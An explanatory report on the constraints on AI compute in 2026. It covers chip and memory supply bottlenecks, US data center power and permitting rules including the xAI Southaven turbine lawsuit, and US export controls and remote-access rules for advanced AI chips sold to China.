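| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About six months |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC, with help from Amkor and SPIL | One to two months, including testing |
| Assembly and installation | Foxconn and several other manufacturers, then the data center operator | About a month to assemble, then six weeks to six months to install |

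### From design to rack

The companies that design AI chips own no factories for their most advanced chips. Some also work with outside partners on design. Google works with Broadcom, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip. Nvidia is by far the largest designer, with $107.6 billion of data center revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, and neoclouds, industrial companies and other buyers accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion. Sales to this second group grew much faster.

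Factories print a chip's circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. ASML sold roughly 50 a year from 2023 to 2025, and TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron compete for them. Other factory tools are scarce too. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, TSMC's expected equipment needs had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate by July, and it reportedly placed this year's orders without pressing for its usual discounts. TSMC now seems to care more about prompt delivery than price.

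The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints chips for every large AI chip designer. Nvidia and Apple hold most of its advanced capacity, though Amazon recently gained a larger share of the 3-nanometer process, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Smaller nanometer figures refer to newer generations of manufacturing technology. Customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay up to 25 percent extra.

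High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix has almost half the market. It now has long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the leading cloud companies, and gives them priority. These agreements cover more than half of the company's total capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

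Packaging joins the processor dies and the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), they sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Testing the finished package has become slow. Nvidia's 2025 generation, Blackwell, reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper did, and its newest, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

Manufacturers then build the packages into racks, typically with 72 Nvidia processors each. Nvidia says cloud companies brought their first Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. Epoch AI assumes that, across all buyers, chips are first used half a quarter to two quarters after Nvidia sells them. At this stage, customers with a finished building and a power connection go first, since chips are useless without them. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports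 that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts the company could ship significantly more chips, but he worried about whether customers would install them on time. TSMC now sends its own staff to check construction and power supply at American data centers.

### The tightest step

In late 2026, the main limit on AI chip production was memory. A year earlier, it was both memory and packaging. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies. Chip designers could in principle get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but almost nobody else was using CoWoS or HBM, so making more chips required more factories.

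Packaging capacity has since expanded quickly. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of more than 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, an increase of about 114 percent. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives 130,000 and 200,000, an increase of 54 percent. In *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), techsoda expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20 percent of demand early in 2026 to 10 percent by the end of the year.

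Memory supply is growing more slowly. SK Hynix told investors in October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, and that it had effectively sold its output through 2029. It expects the whole DRAM market, the type of memory HBM is made from, to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s in 2027 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). HBM output can grow faster than that, but only by taking factory space from the memory used in phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

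Nvidia's possible switch to shorter memory stacks is better evidence of a shortage than SK Hynix's statements or customers' orders, because it would cost Nvidia money. SK Hynix benefits from talk of a shortage, and customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. 이 reports in *일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다* that Nvidia has been considering 8-layer stacks for its coming Rubin Ultra, though each holds less and would probably cost 10 to 20 percent more per unit of memory. The switch would yield more stacks, since 24 memory dies make three 8-layer stacks but only two 12-layer ones. A report from ten days earlier, summarized in *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026), said most Rubin products would keep 12 layers. But SK Hynix has confirmed that some customers are asking for fewer layers, and larger dies would make up much of the lost capacity.

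Prices also support this. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* shows that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise another 121 percent in 2027.

The other candidate for the main limit is TSMC's wafer supply. In January 2026 TSMC's management called wafers the main bottleneck in AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by ksinq (2026), estimated that AI customers would take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's much lower figure covers an earlier year and also counts the older 5-nanometer process. At 86 percent, AI chip designers could gain little more by outbidding phone makers, and wafers would become as hard a limit as memory. Broadcom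 may already have reached that limit. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) described it as short of wafers, packaging, optical components and circuit boards.

Supply limits will ease at different times. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October call with investors, lists new 3-nanometer plants opening in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. SK hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. Part of that delay is deliberate, because memory makers have been through several gluts and want to avoid another. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that SK hynix is building the shells of new factories early but will install equipment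 only as demand appears.

### Why buyers order a year or more ahead

The production times in the table explain most of the limit. Memory takes longer to make than the processor, so the total depends on memory. Making the memory takes six months, packaging and testing take one or two, assembly takes one, and installation takes one and a half to six. Together these add up to roughly 10 to 15 months, not counting any time spent in a queue. Anthropic contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which leaves only a small margin.

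Chip designers have to plan further ahead because their suppliers must build factories. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in October that AMD used to plan one or two years ahead with suppliers and now plans three to five, according to Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026).

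Buyers who pay early get a better place in the queue because they take on some of the supplier's risk. A memory maker that builds a factory based on a forecast loses heavily if the orders don't come. SK Hynix's long-term agreements require a deposit, so the customer shares that loss and SK Hynix can reserve output for it at less risk. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, some buyers have reportedly offered to go further and pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

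Nvidia can reserve supply on a scale nobody else can match. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion in two quarters, with multiyear memory contracts the main cause of the latest rise. At Nvidia's current cost of sales, about $29 billion a quarter, $390 billion would cover more than three years of purchases. Nvidia may also prepay suppliers so that they expand sooner. Memory that Nvidia has reserved is not available to AMD, Google or Amazon, so a developer choosing a chip also depends on how much memory that chip's supplier can secure.

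### Several queues, several sets of software

This is a good reason to use more than one type of chip. Anthropic has contracted for four, designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Each designer has its own reservations at TSMC and the memory makers, so a delay to one doesn't necessarily stop the others. Anthropic can also threaten to move work when a supplier raises its price. But all four designers buy from the same few factories, and using several chips offers little protection when memory runs short.

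Using several kinds of AI chip mostly adds engineering work. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, comes with years of tuned code for the operations neural networks use, and that code does not run on a TPU or a Trainium chip. A developer that uses Nvidia, AMD, TPU and Trainium chips has to write and tune its core routines for each, then check that a model behaves the same way on all of them. On paper, AMD's next chip has 432 gigabytes of memory against 288 for Nvidia's Rubin, and moves data faster. But Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* judges that better hardware alone will not easily close the gap, because of Nvidia's software and networking.

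Mixed fleets are also less flexible. A large training run normally uses one type of chip, because thousands of processors must constantly exchange results over matched network links. A developer with 300,000 processors of each of two types therefore can't easily use all 600,000 for one run. Serving customers is easier to divide between chip types, since each request can go to whichever chips are free.

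### Can governments use the bottlenecks?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the best-known case that governments can regulate AI by controlling chips. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, and very few companies can make advanced ones. A rule that binds ASML, TSMC and three memory makers affects nearly every advanced AI chip in the world.

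The Dutch government has withheld licenses to sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China since 2019, so Chinese chipmakers have had to print fine circuits with older equipment, which takes more passes and produces more defects. Shortages make such export restrictions easier to impose, because a supplier barred from one market can sell to customers waiting elsewhere. Nvidia forecasts about $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter, assuming no sales of data center processors to China.

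The control has gaps, though. TSMC knows which designer ordered a wafer but not always who will use the chip. In 2024 it stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a die matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Limits on new chips also don't affect the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. A government that wanted to slow AI development this way would wait months to see much effect, because chips already in production would still reach data centers. Cutting off a country also gives it a reason to build its own industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

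The more serious objection is that concentration exposes everyone who relies on the same suppliers, including the governments that impose the controls. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war, blockade or severe earthquake there could stop most production of new AI chips. Existing data centers would keep running, so the developers and countries with the most compute would keep their lead, but nobody could replace chips that failed.

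TSMC is expanding outside Taiwan, but slowly. It has committed $265 billion to Arizona and is looking at sites in Texas, yet over the next several years it plans 13 advanced factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The American plants would reduce the harm from a crisis in Taiwan without making the industry much harder to govern, because TSMC would still run them. It has made running the plant a condition even of sharing Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is planning. A strong competitor to TSMC would further reduce the industry's dependence on Taiwan, but governments would then have to regulate another company, possibly in a country that did not share their aims.

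## Who decides whether a data center gets power and permission?

In the United States, no single authority can grant a data center both power and permission to build, and an approval from one body doesn't bind the next.

| Step | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The landowner and the developer, often through an option to buy | Months |
| Zoning and land use | City council or county board, sometimes the voters | A few months to more than a year |
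| Grid study | The local utility and, in much of the country, a regional grid operator | One to two years |
| Connection | The utility or transmission company, which builds the lines and substations | Often several years more |
| Electricity rate | State utility commission | Several months to a year for a new rate |
| Air permit for on-site generation | State or local air agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Months for a small plant, a year or more for a large one |

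Developers work on several of these steps at once. A builder can often finish the data center itself in a year or two, so the schedule usually depends on how long the grid connection takes.

### Waiting for the grid

In a grid study, engineers model the network at its busiest hours with the new customer added. They then remove one line or power plant at a time from the model and check whether the rest can carry the load. If something would overload, they list the upgrades needed first. A withdrawn request can change the results for everyone later in the queue, and withdrawals are common because developers apply in several places for each data center they expect to build. In Texas, requests from large users total about 200 gigawatts, more than double the grid's record peak demand of 85.5 gigawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

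Regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market in much of the country. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. In November 2026 it proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a single 12-month process. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM as saying this should be twice as fast as the current process, which implies a study now takes about two years.

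Building the lines and substations adds more time. Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy, Nearly Half Of Senate Democrats Join* (2026) quotes Ryan McEntush of the venture capital firm a16z, who says that fully connecting a large data center can take 5 to 10 years. His firm invests in energy start-ups, so the upper end deserves some caution. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a firmer figure for power plants. The median project completed in 2025 started operating more than five years after its connection request. That delay also affects data centers, because a region short of power can't serve them until new plants come online.

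### Paying for power whether or not you use it

Utilities worry about building a substation for a customer that never arrives, so many now put data centers on a large-load tariff, a set of rates and conditions for very big users. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026), a note by an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, compared ten of these tariffs. Eight worked like take-or-pay commitments, in which the customer had to pay for 70 to 90 percent of its contracted demand over 10 to 20 years, even if it used less.

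Suppose a developer contracts for 500 megawatts under a tariff with an 80 percent minimum. It pays for at least 400 megawatts every month, even if it draws only 200. At an illustrative charge of $15 per kilowatt per month, the minimum comes to $72 million a year, or about $1.1 billion over 15 years. Many of the contracts AI companies use to rent computing are much shorter than 15 years.

State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, and another 77 were pending across 36 states, according to Smart Electric Power Alliance figures cited by Mondaq (2026). These tariffs seem to discourage speculative requests. AEP Ohio's tariff bills new data centers for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand for up to 12 years. After it took effect, the utility cut its forecast of large-load demand from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the projects no longer in the forecast may have moved to other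 states, though, which helps AEP Ohio's customers only if those projects would have raised their bills.

For a developer that already has its chips, the minimum bill is small next to the cost of delay. Morning Energy estimates that a year's wait for power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt of IT capacity once the hardware has been delivered, compared with under $1 million before construction. On the 500-megawatt site above, cooling and electrical losses might leave 300 megawatts for the computers. A year's delay would then cost at least $2.5 billion, about 35 times the annual minimum.

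### Why developers buy generators

Behind-the-meter generation, power from a plant on the customer's side of the utility meter, lets a data center start operating before its grid connection is ready. According to Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs expects it to supply a quarter of all data centers by 2030. McEntush says every data center he knows of that uses it intends to connect to the grid eventually.

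In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with a combined capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power* (2026). The seller, OnePWR Solutions of Texas, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first considered buying only the electricity, then took over the orders to gain more control. The companies have not confirmed the deal, and there is no evidence yet that the generators are running.

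The generators cost $2 million per megawatt. Allowing for cooling and electrical losses, that is $2.2 million to $3.4 million per megawatt of computers, excluding fuel and running costs. Based on Morning Energy's estimates, the generators would pay for themselves if they brought the chips online about two to five months sooner.

Taking over someone else's orders also gave Anthropic an existing place in a long queue for gas turbines. Pakistan Times reports that turbine orders exceed 100 gigawatts, while manufacturers can build 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. According to an Oak Ridge report, the wait for some large turbines is more than five years.

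A data center with its own power plant still deals with regulators. Most such data centers want the grid as a backup, and utilities charge standby fees that can reach millions of dollars a year. PJM, a grid operator, has proposed letting a customer subtract at most 50 megawatts of on-site generation from its grid usage when PJM calculates the customer's charges. According to Mondaq, even a site with no grid connection needs state and local permits, including an air permit if it burns gas.

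### The turbines at Southaven

SpaceXAI, still named xAI in court papers, ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, said the turbines lacked permits. SpaceXAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental agency required no permit for the turbines. It accepted that they were "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce it. Its complaint listed at least 27 turbines, totaling at least 495 megawatts, all installed between August and December 2025. By July the site had 59, according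 to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines, arguing that AI data centers matter to national security and that only the government can decide to end such a suit. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, and on October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion. She found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, which removes xAI's main defense (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). As of that ruling, she had not decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to grant the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continues.

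In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant. The replacement could take at least a year, and by then some of the turbines will have been at the site for two years. The plaintiffs say the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, near homes and schools.

The penalties are unlikely to deter a company in this position. The maximum civil penalty under the Clean Air Act is about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for a full year, the company would owe about $1.2 billion. If the computers those turbines can power sat idle for a year, that would cost $2.4 billion to $6.6 billion, on Morning Energy's figures. A court order to switch off the turbines would matter much more.

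### The pledge, the regulator and the new law

Until 2026 the federal government mostly let the states decide who pays for data center power. On March 4 President Trump proclaimed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted. They promised to fund all the new generation their data centers need, pay the full cost of grid upgrades, and make minimum payments regardless of how much power they use. They also promised to invest locally and help the grid in emergencies. The pledge is not binding and has no penalties. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argued that it would protect customers only if state legislatures, governors and utility commissions turned it into rules.

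Officials have nonetheless begun to cite the pledge. In an October filing about PJM, the Energy Department used it to argue that large users must pay for the generation they require, according to *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026).

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. On June 18 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose better ones. FERC listed five subjects, including faster studies, the shifting of costs onto other customers, and service for users that can cut their demand on request. It left power plant siting and retail rates to the states.

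All six operators had filed proposals by the end of November. They differ a good deal, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) shows:

- PJM would connect some data centers early if they can cut their usage within five minutes. A first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.
- The Southwest Power Pool, which serves the central plains, would limit the shared funding of upgrades for each connection to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit applies to any project above 50 megawatts, so a 500-megawatt campus that needed $100 million of upgrades would pay $75 million itself.
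- New England's operator would require a data center that wants guaranteed service to bring new power supply with it.

FERC still has to approve these plans. PJM expects to open its faster process to applicants in late November 2027, so the first results would come around the end of 2028.

Faster studies would not add any power plants, and PJM is already short of them. Its July auction for 2028–29 generating capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short. PJM planned to fill the gap with a special purchase, using contracts of up to 15 years. FERC suspended the purchase until February 2027, mainly because PJM had not shown that it would charge the right customers, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). In October FERC also rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large users that had not arranged matching new generation. The commission thought the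 plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

Congress addressed the cost of serving data centers in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a Senate bill to speed up federal permits. The Senate passed it in November, the House passed it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, and Trump signed it on December 3. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) explains that, for sites that connect from that date, utilities may not pass the extra cost on to other retail customers. Utilities must also obtain financial security before they build. If a utility spends $200 million on a substation and the data center closes after paying back $50 million, the operator still owes the remaining $150 million.

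The act also lets states be stricter. They can require a data center to procure its own new generation or accept limits on its grid use, and they can place it behind a factory in the connection queue. The federal part will take longer. FERC has to rewrite its transmission pricing policy and then issue a rule, and The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) calculated from the September text that the final rule could come two and a half years after enactment, which would be mid-2029.

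The act's faster environmental reviews will help most data centers only indirectly. They apply to projects that need a federal decision, such as interstate power lines and pipelines, while cities, counties and states decide on most data centers. The act generally limits federal environmental reviews to one or two years and gives opponents 150 days to sue in most cases, down from six years. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed the act, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

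### Local votes and statewide pauses

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted every measure. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives a figure of 45, based on a tracking site early the next morning, when five places had reported no results. Ballotpedia's figure of "at least 50" covers ballots throughout 2026. All three counts show the same single defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects.

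Ohio held 21 of the votes. Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers outright, each with more than three-quarters of the vote. In Trenton, 80 percent of voters approved a ban on any data center that draws more than 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt cap is the most common kind of limit. A site under that cap could run about 17,000 H100s at most, too few for the large training runs of a frontier developer. But many of the measures won't stop projects already under way, because state law often protects a developer that has its approvals.

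Some states have considered pauses of their own:

- **Maine:** The legislature passed a moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay.
- **New York:** Legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 to stop new permits for at least three years.
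- **Texas:** Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the grid during an energy audit, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections.
- **Georgia:** Keisha Lance Bottoms, who supports a statewide moratorium, won the governorship.

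Hinojosa and Bottoms take office in January 2027. Lasting moratoriums would probably need their legislatures' votes.

### Would a pause help?

Supporters of a pause argue that residents bear burdens they never agreed to. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and that Black-led groups in Memphis began much of the current opposition when they challenged SpaceXAI's pollution. Developers have often asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so neighbors learned of projects late. The Southaven case also suggests that enforcement after construction is too slow to protect people nearby.

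The other argument is about electricity bills, and the evidence varies by region. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's agenda, finds no evidence that data centers are a major driver of household rates so far, though it wants them to pay their own way. Loris argues in *Speed to Power*, written for the National Taxpayers Union, that a big new customer can lower rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. That can happen where a utility has spare capacity, but PJM has none. Its independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three recent capacity auctions to data centers, nearly half the total. Everyone in the region pays those prices. A pause would address them, at least until new power plants opened, but a tariff that charges a data center for its own substation does not.

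A pause also has drawbacks. The town gives up tax revenue and construction jobs, and the developer may build somewhere with weaker rules. National Law Review notes that limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable, so a pause would favor the companies that already have the most capacity. It would also make on-site gas generation more attractive to an AI company with chips on order, unless the pause covered that too.

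The case for a pause based on electricity bills is strongest in places such as PJM's territory, where demand has outrun supply, and weak where a utility has spare power and a strict tariff. Local conditions on each project may deal with pollution, noise and water use better than a general pause.

Ireland has tried something close to a pause. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to judge data center applications by location and by whether the applicant could supply its own power, and new connections around Dublin practically stopped. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, because sites that already had contracts kept using more power. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the informal freeze with conditions. A large new data center must provide generation or storage to match its demand, on site or nearby,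 and must eventually cover 80 percent of its annual use with new Irish renewable power. BAAJA allows American states to impose the first requirement, and New England's grid operator has proposed a similar one.

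## Who may buy or rent advanced AI chips?

An American developer can fill an American data center with AI chips without a license. But a seller needs a license to supply the same chips to a Chinese company, wherever that company wants to install them. Since November 19, 2026, providers have also needed a license to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s, or the equivalent, outside the United States.

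The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. The controls cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because BIS claims authority over foreign products that depend on certain American technology, and every advanced chip factory uses such technology.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. For an H100, with its 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, that gives:

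1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The 16-bit rating, half the speed at twice the length, gives the same answer. One H100e is therefore worth about 15,800 TPP.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the current tests in October 2023 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without it, a designer could split a fast chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to wire together. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule did not change these technical limits.

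A license is permission for a particular sale or set of sales. To apply, the seller must identify the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can show an exceptional reason, so few sellers apply. Under case-by-case review, BIS considers each application with no default answer.

US export restrictions are strictest for Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can't avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

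### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses to send the fastest AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Closed a gap in the chip tests; extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide; never enforced it |
| January 2026 | Moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
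| November 2026 | Restricted remote access through foreign data centers; formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule |

The 2022 controls were based on both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion in 2023, which brought both chips under control. It also extended licensing to 43 countries because China was using some of them as transit points, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, with under a sixth of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

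The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have applied worldwide. Eighteen allies could have bought freely, while many other countries would have had a national cap. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that a single buyer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside the licensing system. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but shortly before then BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in force.

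### Licensed sales to China

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000 TPP, does not. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

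- its total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers;
- the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample of every shipment;
- the buyer will screen its own customers for unauthorized remote users.

The second promise is hard to keep while memory makers are turning away orders, because an H200 uses the same kind of memory as the chips American developers are waiting for. Oddly, a Chinese company can also get case-by-case review under the rule for H200s in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for H200s in Malaysia.

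On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, bypassed his own party's administration and published the government's licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. The figures cover December 2025 to May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review.

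If all those chips arrived, they would total between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100e, depending on the mix of Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Very few of the advanced chips approved for export to China have arrived. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) describes records that list the large orders as approved but "not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The American conditions on the exports, which included a 25 percent fee for the US government, are part of the reason so few chips have arrived.

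China's government also restricts purchases of American AI chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centers to use domestic AI chips. In January 2026, as BIS was loosening its export policy, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to block Nvidia's H200 chips. Beijing wants its companies to support Huawei and other domestic chip designers, and it says it distrusts the security of American chips.

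### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that computing services fell outside its rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider ships nothing to the user, since the chip stays where it is and only the customer's data and results travel.

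Chinese developers have reportedly made extensive use of foreign cloud services and overseas data centers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. In a November 2026 letter to the Commerce secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* (2026).

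BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. That is a small amount. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed it, as do four racks of Nvidia's GB300. At 35 percent utilization, those H100s would deliver:

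758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 12 years at that speed, and a run of 10²⁵ about 14 months. A careful developer can still do useful work under the limit, though. DeepSeek's V3, a small model by 2026 standards, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 chips could supply in five months.

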